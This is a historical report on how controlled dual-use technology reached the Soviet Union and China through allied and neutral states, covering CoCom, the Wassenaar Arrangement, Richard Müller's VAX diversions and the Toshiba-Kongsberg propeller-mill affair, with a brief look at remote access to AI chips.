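# Allied States as Routes for Controlled Technology, from CoCom to AI Chips

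## Export controls among allies and how technology gets past them

An export control is a law that requires government permission, usually a license for one sale, before listed goods can leave a country. The hardest arguments about these laws concern dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, machine tools and computers. Since 1950 the United States and its allies have tried to keep the most advanced dual-use technology away from rival states, chiefly the Soviet Union during the Cold War and China and Russia today. They have had to do this jointly because one country's ban achieves little when the buyer can order the same machine from another country.

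Joint control can fail because each country in the group has its own firms, customs officers and foreign policy. Technology that the group meant to withhold has sometimes reached the rival through a member. This report calls the rival the adversary because the controls are aimed at it, without passing judgment on the country. Diversion is the delivery of a controlled item to a user or place that its license or terms of sale did not allow. A conduit is a state whose firms, territory or government provided the route for a diversion, whether or not that government knew.

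### How CoCom worked

The first joint system was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and targeted the communist states. Its seven original members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1953 West Germany, Japan, Canada, Turkey and four others had joined, and Spain and Australia brought the number to seventeen in the 1980s.

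No treaty created CoCom. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which did research on technology for the US Congress, doubted that a written founding agreement had ever existed. Members had a gentlemen's agreement that their own licensing would follow the rules they settled together. The informality helped several European governments that did not want to defend a trade embargo to their own voters. West German officials told the Office that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

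CoCom members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and argued mostly over the industrial list, which contained the dual-use items. Members were not to sell some of these items to a communist country without the committee's consent. They could sell others up to a fixed quantity, or without a limit if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. CoCom never published the lists, but members published national lists that were nearly identical. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so readers could work out which ones CoCom controlled. By one estimate, the industrial embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

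A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask its government to seek an exception at CoCom's weekly meeting. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale, but members seldom objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) observed that the United States was the member most likely to do so. In 1977 members turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had opposed 30 of those. The United States also used the procedure most, accounting for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978, largely because American firms led the world in computers.

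CoCom had a permanent secretariat of about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989). The figures come from a newspaper article by Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official who had campaigned for tighter controls and had a strong reason to emphasize CoCom's lack of resources, but nobody seems to have thought it was well equipped.

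CoCom left enforcement to its members. It had no inspectors and no penalties, and a firm that broke the rules answered only to its own country's customs service, police and courts. In 1951 the US Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end American aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. No president ever cut off aid under it, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that this did not prove countries had complied, since the president could waive the penalty and did.

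The remaining safeguards were documents. Under the import certificate system, the importing country's government certified that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its approval. Sellers to communist buyers also collected signed statements identifying the end user (whoever would finally use the item) and the purpose. An American official conceded to the Office that these statements might have limited effect, but said "it makes us feel good" to receive them.

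A member could also export without asking CoCom for approval. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind on learning that similar machines were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. According to Wrubel, the committee rejected the request on the ground that France had never admitted to supplying such machines. Cyril Bath lost the order, although French exporters had been selling such machines without CoCom's approval.

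### Why the members disagreed

The allies readily agreed to control weapons, but they disagreed about how indirect a military use could be and still justify losing a sale. The United States was willing to block sales over much more indirect uses than the others were. In the 1970s, American officials wanted to shift the emphasis of controls from finished products to the know-how for making them. Other allies replied that their laws let them control equipment but not knowledge.

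Economic interests explain part of the gap. According to figures Wrubel cites, trade with the communist bloc made up 1.7 percent of American exports in the early 1980s, compared with 2 to 6 percent of total trade for the larger West European countries. American leverage had also declined. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

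The American firm Sperry-Univac had hoped to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. President Carter denied the license on political grounds in July 1978 and reversed himself in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. American businesspeople saw allies profiting from American restraint. Europeans suspected that Washington used controls to hold up competitors, and the United States reinforced this suspicion by regularly missing CoCom's deadline for deciding on other countries' requests. One French official described the members' attitude as "I shall prevent you from selling it until I acquire the product too."

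The Office of Technology Assessment gathered these views in interviews that it called impressionistic, and it thought the worst suspicions might well be unfounded. The suspicions still mattered, because a government that sees an ally's security argument as a pretext for commercial advantage has little reason to police its own exporters on that ally's behalf.

### What changed with Wassenaar

After the Soviet Union broke up, CoCom's seventeen members agreed to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. Members still agree on common lists by consensus and undertake to control the items on them. The decision on any particular sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State," according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*.

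No member can veto another's sale. A member may even sell an item to a destination where another has just refused to sell it, a practice known as undercutting. If a member licenses a sensitive item essentially identical to one that another member denied in the previous three years, it must tell the others within 60 days. In 1999 the United States proposed banning undercutting. The Congressional Research Service recounts that Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the idea.

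The arrangement also has no named target. American negotiators wanted it aimed at Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but most of the others preferred a general commitment to security and stability, with each government deciding which countries were a concern. China has never been a member, while Russia has been one from the beginning, having promised in June 1995 to sign no new weapons contracts with Iran. Members report sales of sensitive dual-use goods only when the destination is outside the arrangement, so they need not report sales to Russia.

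Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that Wassenaar is far looser than CoCom was and that Russia has obstructed updates to the lists. Russia has not blocked every change, however. The European Union's September 2026 list update drew on decisions that Wassenaar members took in 2025, along with extra commitments by EU states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

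The United States has therefore bypassed Wassenaar in controlling chips and chipmaking equipment for China, negotiating with governments one at a time. This takes time, and Lind and Mastanduno note that Chinese firms stockpiled equipment between the American announcement and the partners' own rules.

### Why American control follows the goods abroad

A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from the first country that received it to another country. The United States never left re-exports entirely to the receiving country's rules and enforcement. A French firm that had received a computer under an American license and wanted to sell it to Moscow first had to apply to the Commerce Department in Washington, just as an American exporter would.

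There were two reasons for this. American officials did not trust every ally to enforce CoCom's rules, and CoCom gave them no way to compel enforcement. The United States also controlled many items that CoCom did not, often because American firms were almost the only suppliers, and these unilateral controls would be useless if the goods could be re-exported from France or West Germany.

The United States still claims authority over American goods after they leave the country. The regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports, cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located" and some foreign goods that contain controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, also covers products that foreign firms make with American technology. This rule matters most for semiconductors, since almost every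 chip factory in the world depends on American tools or design software.

Allies have resented American re-export controls from the start as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981, when the Reagan administration barred the sale of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and applied the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American parts. European governments told their companies to carry out their contracts anyway. Britain and France passed laws forbidding firms on their territory to comply with such orders. According to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, this quarrel is why no other country afterwards agreed to require its own permission for re-exports.

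AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train and run large AI models. A dealer in a third country who sends one on to China may break American law without breaking the law of the country where he works. The local police, who could most easily stop him, may then have no offense to charge him with.

### The roles an ally can play

"Ally" here means a CoCom member, a Wassenaar member aligned with the United States, or a state with close security ties to it. "Partner" means a place, such as Singapore or Malaysia, that is none of these but trades closely with the United States under its rules. Controlled technology can pass through either kind of country in four ways.

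A country is a maker when one of its own firms sells a controlled product or design to the adversary. The best-known example is the 1987 scandal over Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg, which had supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines to make submarine propellers.

An allied state is a transit point when a controlled item from elsewhere passes through it, either by re-export or by transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate port on the way to their destination. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which cooperated with CoCom without being members, were also common routes around its controls.

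An allied state acts as a host when controlled chips stay in a data center on its soil and an adversary's engineers use them over a network. This is called remote access, and the Soviet Union had nothing like it. Traditional controls apply when goods cross a border, but with remote access only data does. In 2023, the analyst Emily Weinstein remarked that Chinese firms could rent Nvidia chips from any cloud provider and "that's totally legal."

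An approver is a government that permits the sale, either by granting a license or by deciding that the item needs none. The United States has itself been an approver. Lind and Mastanduno describe how the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. The sale probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their missiles.

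A single country can hold two roles in the same affair, most often maker and approver. Its roles do not establish what its government knew. Firms deceive some governments with false descriptions of the goods or invented customers. Other governments receive warnings and do not act on them, and others know exactly what is being exported and consent to it. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because better inspectors can catch a forger but cannot stop exports that a ministry has knowingly licensed.

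Of the three, looking away is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what particular officials knew and when. Many American executives in the 1970s believed that foreign competitors broke CoCom's rules with their governments' connivance. The Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence mostly circumstantial or anecdotal. According to Wrubel, the United States also overlooked its allies' evasions until the Toshiba affair, because it feared that pressing them would destroy CoCom.

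### How the cases were chosen

The eight cases that follow range from Soviet purchases of computers and machine tools in the 1980s to Chinese firms renting AI chips abroad. Each had to involve a route through an ally or close partner that is documented in primary sources, such as court filings, official inquiries or government statements. Together, the cases had to cover all four roles.

Famous cases are a biased sample. A diversion becomes a case when a defector talks, a prosecutor brings charges or a reporter obtains the invoices, so the routes that worked best are the most likely to be missing. The known cases probably include too many governments that were deceived and too few that consented. During the CoCom years, American officials treated evidence against member governments as highly sensitive and settled such matters privately at senior level, whereas a firm that lied on a license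 application could end up in open court. Requiring primary sources makes the bias worse because it favors countries whose courts and parliaments publish what they find.

A list of scandals also leaves out the licensed machines that were never diverted. Without knowing how many there were, researchers cannot calculate a diversion rate, the share of controlled items lawfully sent to a country that are later diverted.

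## Western Europe's middlemen and the VAX computers of 1983

The fullest official account of how the Soviet Union got around CoCom is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Pentagon released it that September, while the Reagan administration was pressing American companies and allied governments to accept stricter controls, and it reads like an argument for those controls. The report says the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup." Its estimates of the damage need checking against other evidence.

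Their account of Soviet organization is more reliable, because some of it probably came from Soviet files. They wrote only that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. A likely source is Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. France gave Reagan copies, according to *Stealing for the Soviet Union*, an article by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider.

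### The trade-diversion program

The Soviet Union ran two programs for collecting Western technology, apparently under separate management. One, under the Military Industrial Commission, which brought together the heads of the arms-making ministries, sought blueprints and samples. Designers in those ministries asked for a particular document or device, the commission set aside money for it, and officers of the KGB or the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) usually went to get it. In the early 1980s, for example, the electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. The Soviets obtained one and copied its design, and the Pentagon thought this had saved them several hundred man-years of work.

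The trade-diversion program bought dual-use equipment in bulk for Soviet factories. The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran it with the intelligence services, mainly through a department that grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. Most of them were KGB or GRU officers under cover as trade officials, and the GRU seems to have handled more of the deals. The 1985 report is less certain about this program than about the commission's work. It describes the trade program as "probably less structured" and says only that it appeared to be behind most of the diversions worldwide.

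Whole production lines were worth buying because samples could not solve the Soviet Union's main problem. The Pentagon's analysts rated Soviet basic research highly but found Soviet engineering weak at turning designs into products that a plant could make in large numbers. A sample chip helps a designer, but making thousands like it takes furnaces and test equipment. In one year in the early 1970s, the program illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow silicon, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which alter its electrical properties. The next year it added 24 pullers and 64 furnaces.

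By the early 1980s the Soviets had bought more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of it uncontrolled, covering every stage from preparing the material to testing the finished circuit. The analysts suspected that some single operations had delivered a complete production line. Soviet buyers had also legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon until Western governments restricted it around 1980, after which they got it by diversion.

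### Traders for hire

Soviet trade and intelligence officers often negotiated these purchases but preferred to leave the buying and shipping to Western businessmen, whom the Office of the Secretary of Defense called "diverters-for-hire." Some worked for a fixed fee and others for a percentage of the price. They knew the electronics market, and some had approached the Soviets themselves. The Soviets wanted someone who could deliver on schedule, at close to the agreed price, without causing trouble.

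Buying through a trader was simpler and less risky for the Soviet Union than running an agent, whom an intelligence officer had to recruit, meet in secret and keep under discipline. If the police caught an agent, they might catch the officer too. A trader typically signed or agreed his contract in Moscow and was paid by letter of credit. He was responsible for setting up front companies and for finding, storing and moving the goods, and sometimes he also installed and serviced the machines. If customs officers stopped a shipment, the Soviet Union lost the goods but seldom a spy.

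The arrangement also made him hard to prosecute. The evidence of the real sale was in Moscow, and investigators in the West found only a series of companies selling computers to one another. The manufacturer at the start of the chain had usually been deceived. American prosecutors could charge a foreign trader, but they had trouble getting custody of him. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984), a US federal court indicted two West Germans, Richard Müller and Werner Bruchhausen, in 1977, but both were still free in 1984 because illegal trading was not an extraditable offense.

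People who lived in the United States were easier to prosecute. In July 1983 a jury in Alexandria, Virginia, convicted a local man of illegally shipping integrated circuits and other electronics to Austria. Even then, *Jury Convicts Exporter of Sensitive Items* (Tan, 1983) reported only that the goods were "possibly" meant for the Soviet bloc.

### Richard Müller and the seven VAXes

Müller had been supplying the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. According to the Pentagon, he at one time had more than 75 firms in Austria, France, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and West Germany. In 1984 the CIA put the number at more than sixty. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, told Congress that he stood "in awe of his ability" to create front companies with no visible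 connection to him.

The United States put him on a list of barred customers in 1981, but according to Time he then bought two new VAX 11-780 computers from the West German subsidiary of their American maker, Digital Equipment Corporation. He bought them through Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled, and the machines later went missing. Barring a person by name does little good if he can buy through a company that is not on the list.

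His best-known operation came late in 1983, when he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers with related hardware and software. The VAX was a powerful minicomputer, smaller and cheaper than a mainframe. The Pentagon believed Moscow wanted it mainly because engineers could design chips on it, so the computers would have complemented the production equipment Moscow was already buying through the trade program.

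Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for technology security, gave Congress a more alarming list of uses, which included simulating missile targeting faster than real time, simulating the flight of intercontinental missiles, and directing anti-aircraft guns. He added that several highly classified American defense systems had an identical configuration. Bryen was arguing for tighter controls on the machines, and his list described what they could do.

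The equipment went from the United States to a Müller front company in South Africa, then to another in West Germany, and was meant to continue through Sweden to the Soviet Union. West German customs officers intercepted part of it in Hamburg, and Swedish officers stopped another part at Helsingborg. The Insider reports that 50 tons were seized in Hamburg and another 100 tons at Helsingborg ten days later, whereas the 1984 magazine article, written much closer to the event, mentions several VAX computers and 30 tons of peripheral equipment.

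It is also unclear how much got through. Bryen told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the authorities had recovered seven of fifteen containers and that the rest had reached the Soviets. The Pentagon's report a year later said that Sweden and West Germany had seized "much of it." Both statements may be accurate, since one container can hold a computer and another only cables.

The magazine's estimate of what Moscow gained is harder to accept. It gave five years as a conservative figure for the time saved in computer technology, software and integrated circuits. The Pentagon soon afterwards estimated the West's entire lead in microelectronics at four to six years. Time saved on research is not quite the same as a lead, but it is hard to believe that eight containers saved Moscow almost as much time as the whole lead.

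The magazine described up to six Western countries as unwitting conduits, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that South Africa, West Germany or Sweden knew where the machines were going. All three were transit points, as the previous section defines the term. The operation failed in West Germany and Sweden because customs officers there acted in time.

It is disputed whether Bonn was equally vigilant in general. Ingrid Köppe, a member of the Bundestag for the small opposition group Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, sat on the inquiry into East Germany's secret foreign trade. In her dissenting report of 1994, the *Abweichender Bericht*, she concluded that successive West German governments had known who was supplying East Germany with embargoed goods and had taken no serious steps to stop them. In her view, the intelligence services let the dealers carry on because they hoped to recruit informants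 among them. The government defended its contacts with East German trade officials by saying that it had wanted to help ordinary East Germans and could not do so if it angered their rulers with protests or trade restrictions.

Köppe opposed the government, and she was studying East German purchasing, so her findings do not show that Bonn knew about the VAX shipment. But she worked from intelligence files, and the larger parties conceded in their own report that much of the East German trade organization's business would have been impossible without Western partners. They considered the partners' conduct outside the inquiry's scope.

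By the end of 1984 Müller was out of reach behind the Iron Curtain. In June 1989 he turned himself in and was released on high bail, according to Kahl's *Gesuchter Ost-Händler stellt sich* (1989) in the newspaper Die Welt. How the case ended is unclear, but it did not put his companies out of business. In 1991 German intelligence found that his network had formed new ties with Asimex, a trading firm founded by the East German secret police. The connection ran through a Berlin company partly owned by a Müller firm in Liechtenstein, and one of the Berlin company's managers had worked for an East German state trading firm.

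Bruchhausen, whom the CIA had linked to as many as fifty front companies, fared worse. A federal judge in California eventually sentenced him to 15 years in prison and a $15,000 fine for wire fraud over exports of computer and radio equipment worth more than $6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Bruchhausen told the judge he felt like "a pawn in a political chess game."

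### The neutral states

Sweden was a useful last stop because, like Austria, Switzerland and Finland, it was outside CoCom. All four bought advanced Western equipment and traded with the Soviet bloc, so a smuggler could import goods as ordinary Western trade and re-export them under looser rules.

Austria was the favorite place to register front companies, and The Insider cites an estimate of about a hundred there. These firms bought legally from manufacturers such as IBM and Siemens. Some posed as service centers or research institutes in Yugoslavia but sent the goods to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union.

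The American campaign against these routes began with a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. In 1976 it recommended selling neutral countries only what the United States would also sell to Moscow. The Carter administration found this too harsh, but Reagan's officials took up the idea. In October 1981 the US Customs Service launched Operation Exodus to catch smugglers, and by 1983 the operation had 300 full-time agents.

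*The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Washington then combined threats with a reward. In 1984, American officials warned the Austrians that they would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless they tightened their controls on re-exports. Austria eventually tightened them. Sweden had its defense procurement agency check that companies kept their promises about American technology, and the United States stopped accepting license applications that the agency had not approved first.

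Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act of 1985, a neutral country that introduced controls comparable to CoCom's could receive the same treatment as a member, which spared its companies from applying for a separate license for each purchase. Businesspeople called this "Gold Card" status. Switzerland was the first neutral to get it and Finland the second, which annoyed the Swedes.

Finland is the best documented of the four because Jensen-Eriksen worked from Finnish government and company archives. In 1979 the Finnish security police believed that "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology were passing through the country. The government could stop much of this traffic quietly, since exporters to the Soviet Union needed its permission and the central bank handled all their payments. In the mid-1980s American officials repeatedly told the Finns in private that they knew of no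 substantial leaks.

They put pressure on Finland all the same. Richard Perle, then an assistant secretary of defense, told Finnish diplomats in 1986 that allied governments would hardly obey tougher CoCom rules if the Soviets could buy from a neutral country instead. The same reasoning applied to goods that Finland made itself. The Finnish company Rauma-Repola had agreed in 1985 to build the Soviet Union two research submersibles that could dive to six kilometers. It had briefed CIA officers in Helsinki throughout, and they had raised no objection.

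In February 1986 Washington reversed itself, fearing that the Soviets would use the vessels to cut undersea cables or remove the sensors that tracked their submarines. The American ambassador told President Mauno Koivisto that the United States had frozen export licenses for Finland until the matter was settled. Koivisto replied that he had no legal means of stopping a private company. Rauma-Repola delivered the two submersibles late and with reduced performance, and accepted no further orders. An exchange of letters in June 1987 assigned the national industry confederation to screen exports for technology on the CoCom lists, and Finland got its Gold Card status.

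The arrangement allowed Finland to remain officially neutral, but it limited how far Finnish courts could enforce the controls. Judges convicted two businessmen of treason for buying computer equipment in the West and selling it to the Soviet Union. In 1991 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules, and the men only had to pay fines for breaking Finnish export regulations.

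Jensen-Eriksen thinks Finland's controls may have been more effective than Austria's or Sweden's. The Swedish evidence is consistent with this. In the late 1980s the magazine Svensk Tidskrift judged that the Soviets were still collecting technology in and through Sweden much as before, though under more difficult conditions.

### Did the Western lead shrink?

The 1985 report claimed that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, mostly because of equipment obtained through the trade program.

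The 1985 figures are uncertain. In 1984 Perle had also told Congress that the American lead had once been 10 to 12 years, but he dated that to the mid-1960s and put the current lead at three to five. Two accounts from the same department, about a year apart, disagreed by a decade about when the decline began. The passage that gives the 1985 figures does not explain how they were measured. A lead in years can mean several things, since a laboratory may match a foreign chip long before a factory can make it in quantity.

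Later writers differ in emphasis but do not settle the question. Jensen-Eriksen writes that the Soviet Union was "falling ever further behind the United States" as electronics transformed industry. His remark does not refute the Pentagon's estimate, because he is describing the whole economy and offers no measurement of his own for chips. The Insider accepts that the gap narrowed considerably during the 1970s, but argues that copying replaced research and left the Soviet Union dependent on imports.

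These views are compatible if buying Western equipment helped Soviet factories catch up with one generation of chips and did much less for the next. The 1985 authors expected something like this. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080 processor so closely that they kept its number in the name of their version. To copy newer chips, they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master far more complicated manufacturing steps. The authors warned that this would take much longer and could widen the gap again.

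Such copying could take years, as East Germany's experience with a later VAX suggests. Engineers at the state computer maker Robotron began cloning the MicroVAX II in 1986, and the clone went into series production in 1990, the year East Germany ceased to exist.

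## Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg and the Soviet propeller mills

Richard Müller relied on manufacturers who did not know where their computers were going. In the early 1980s, two companies in allied countries knowingly supplied a Soviet shipyard and lied about it to their own governments. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold eight giant milling machines to the yard, in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled four of them. When the sales became public in 1987, American politicians accused the two companies of making Soviet submarines much harder to find.

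### Why the number of axes mattered

A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating cutter. An axis is one independent way it can move the cutter or the workpiece, either along a straight line or by turning. The shapes it can cut depend on how many axes it can drive at once. With two, it can follow any curve on a flat surface. With three, it can shape a hollow or a bulge, but the cutter always points the same way. Five axes let the cutter tilt as it travels, so it can follow a twisted surface such as a propeller blade. Machines with more than five axes coordinate additional moving parts, such as a second cutting head.

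A numerical controller, in effect a small computer, works out these movements and drives the motors, so CoCom restricted the controllers. According to Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a study from the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, members' firms could freely sell the Soviet bloc only controllers that drove two axes at once and had no programmable computer. Controllers that drove three axes required permission from the exporter's government, which Western governments usually gave, and anything more was banned.

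### The two sales

In the autumn of 1979 the Soviet import agency Tekmashimport asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled mills. Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, approached Toshiba Machine, which sent a negotiator. Japanese export officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual agent, handled the export.

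The first order was for four MBP-110 mills, each two stories high. They could drive nine axes at once and cut propellers up to 11 meters across. The Soviet negotiators insisted on Kongsberg controllers and wanted both companies to supply equipment of higher quality than CoCom allowed. Bernard John Green, the British manager who ran Kongsberg's sales to communist countries, led the talks on the Norwegian side. Kongsberg signed its contract on 24 April 1981.

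Each company then deceived its own government. Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for a license to export a model called the TDP 70/110. Wrubel notes that this model did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Toshiba Machine described it as a two-axis machine that would help an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was selling the NC2000, a simple controller it had developed for the Soviet bloc. The controller it shipped under that name was built for nine axes.

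Toshiba Corporation, the parent company, later hired an American and a Japanese law firm to investigate. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* summarized their findings in September 1987. The partners had altered the mills to a lower standard before shipping them, and Kongsberg employees restored the full capability in Leningrad. The lawyers concluded that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had authorized the deception. Wako Koeki knew about it, but C. Itoh apparently did not.

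The mills were shipped in 1983 and the first half of 1984. Customs officers in Japan and Norway checked documents and were not equipped to examine the machines. Unlike Müller's companies, the exporters did not hide the destination or send the goods through a third country. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the mills, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check on the machines. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985.

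Toshiba Machine made a second sale, this time without Kongsberg. It shipped four smaller five-axis propeller mills in 1984 and described them as drilling machines. MITI again raised no objection.

Toshiba Machine's two contracts were worth about $17 million and $10.7 million. Estimates for Kongsberg vary more: King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives $10.4 million, but Wicken puts the contract at about $2 million. The lower figure is more likely, since Norwegian accounts valued the four controller orders at 16 million kroner, or somewhat under $3 million at 1981 exchange rates.

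The sum was small for the risk involved, but Kongsberg's data division was desperate for orders. It had hardly ever made a profit, and in the early 1980s its managers were selling off parts of it and threatening to close the rest. Green said the company would have lost the Toshiba order if it had followed CoCom's rules. The division closed in 1985 despite the order. The police found no sign that anyone at Kongsberg had profited personally.

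Some Toshiba Machine employees justified the sale by saying that companies in other countries were also breaking the rules. The Norwegian police later showed that this was true.

It is less clear whether MITI was only a victim. Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report from May 1987 about a memo in which a ministry official explained CoCom's procedures to Toshiba Machine and suggested ways around them. If the report was accurate, some officials were helping the exporter. The rest of the record fits a simpler failure, in which the ministry believed the forms it read.

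### How the sales came out

Wako Koeki dismissed Kumagai, who allegedly demanded money for his silence. When Toshiba Machine did not pay, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985 and described the deal. Japanese officials gave this account, and Wicken finds it the most convincing. Pentagon officials maintained that they had pieced the story together from clues. Both accounts may be true, since Kumagai's letter would have been a reason to look harder at existing intelligence.

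MITI investigated in early 1986. According to Toshiba's lawyers, Toshiba Machine employees destroyed documents and lied to the ministry, apparently with their president's approval, and MITI closed the inquiry.

The best account of the US government's next steps is *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by an officer whose name the agency has withheld. According to the article, the CIA first learned in early to mid-1986 that the Soviets had acquired a large number of significant machine tools. The United States raised this with the Japanese government, which denied it. In December 1986 Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense, raised it again with fuller evidence. The Japanese government rejected his approach, relying on information from Toshiba.

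The Pentagon's representative then presented the evidence against both companies to the other allies at a CoCom meeting in Paris on 26 and 27 January 1987, without first warning the rest of the American delegation.

Norway was skeptical at first. Its defense minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later explained that earlier American accusations against Norwegian firms had come to nothing. The trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's license applications, which the company had falsified, and found no sign of a breach. But the prosecutor general ordered an investigation on 27 February, and by April the police had confirmed the American account.

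Japan took longer. MITI reopened its inquiry only after the *Washington Times* broke the story on 20 March, and Toshiba Machine again sent the ministry false statements, stamped with the company president's seal. On 30 April the police raided 14 of the company's offices and employees' homes. The CIA chronology puts Japan's admission that the sales violated CoCom's rules between May and July.

Most breaches of CoCom's rules never reached the newspapers. Wicken attributes the publicity about this one to a fight in Washington. Early in 1987 the House of Representatives was considering a bill to relax American controls on exports to other CoCom countries, and the Pentagon's export-control office was losing the argument. Richard Perle, who oversaw that office, hinted at the affair to Congress in March, and in July he testified that the House's changes would open the way to "dozens of Toshibas."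 The Norwegian and Japanese police confirmed the case against the companies, but the claims of military damage came largely from the officials opposing the bill, which is a reason for caution about those claims.

### What the Norwegian police found

Norway wanted to keep the United States from punishing Kongsberg, and a thorough investigation was its best argument. The police gathered about 10,000 pages of company records and published a report in October 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, the report showed that Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerized devices between 1974 and 1984 in breach of the rules. Most had gone to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own machine tools and re-exported them. Two had ended up in China.

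Other accounts give the number of illegal sales as "more than 100." Wicken, who worked from the police report, explains the difference by noting that the police examined 141 controllers and judged that 112 had been sold in breach of CoCom's rules. His figures allow a rough breakdown, although the groups add up to one fewer than his total.

| Controllers sold to the Soviet Union | Number | Position under CoCom's rules |
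|---|---|---|
| Computerized CNC300, 1974–1976, mostly for five-axis mills | 32 | Members disagreed on whether the rules covered them |
| NC2000 for two axes | 29 | Allowed |
| NC2000 for three axes | 55 | Allowed with government permission, which Kongsberg did not seek |
| NC2000 for four axes | 7 | Not allowed, though witnesses said they ran three-axis machines |
| Computerized CNC2000 for the Atommash plant, from 1978 | 3 | Not allowed |
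| NC2000 for five axes, on French mills, early 1980s | 10 | Not allowed |
| NC2000 for nine axes, on Toshiba Machine's mills | 4 | Not allowed |

The police total of 112 seems to include everything except the 29 two-axis units. It therefore includes the 32 early controllers, for which the police said nobody could blame Kongsberg, and the 55 that would probably have received a license. Wicken thinks only the last three groups, 17 controllers in all, gave the Soviet Union something it could not have bought legally. In those sales, Kongsberg knowingly misled its government.

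Not all the controllers were for propellers, although the newspaper's account implied they were. The largest order, for 58 units, came from Atommash, a Volgodonsk maker of equipment for nuclear power plants.

The French route was the oldest and most important. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied computerized controllers for five-axis mills made by the French firm Ratier-Forest, later called Forest Line. The mills cut ship propellers, propeller models and turbine blades. Customers included a shipyard in Kiev and the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, which later received Toshiba Machine's mills. When CoCom discussed the sales in 1976, France said it had not submitted them for approval because it disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package. In effect, France had approved its own manufacturer's exports. Norway was little stricter, and even after that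 meeting it did not ask Kongsberg for the French import certificates that CoCom's rules required.

Kongsberg also sold controllers to toolmakers in Sweden, Italy and West Germany for their East European customers. Wicken does not say which of these sales were illegal, and Forest Line is the only European toolmaker that he or the newspapers name. After the police report appeared, staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met representatives of France, Italy, West Germany, Britain and Japan and demanded that they investigate. The report also mentioned signs that American companies had broken the rules, and the police passed this information to Washington.

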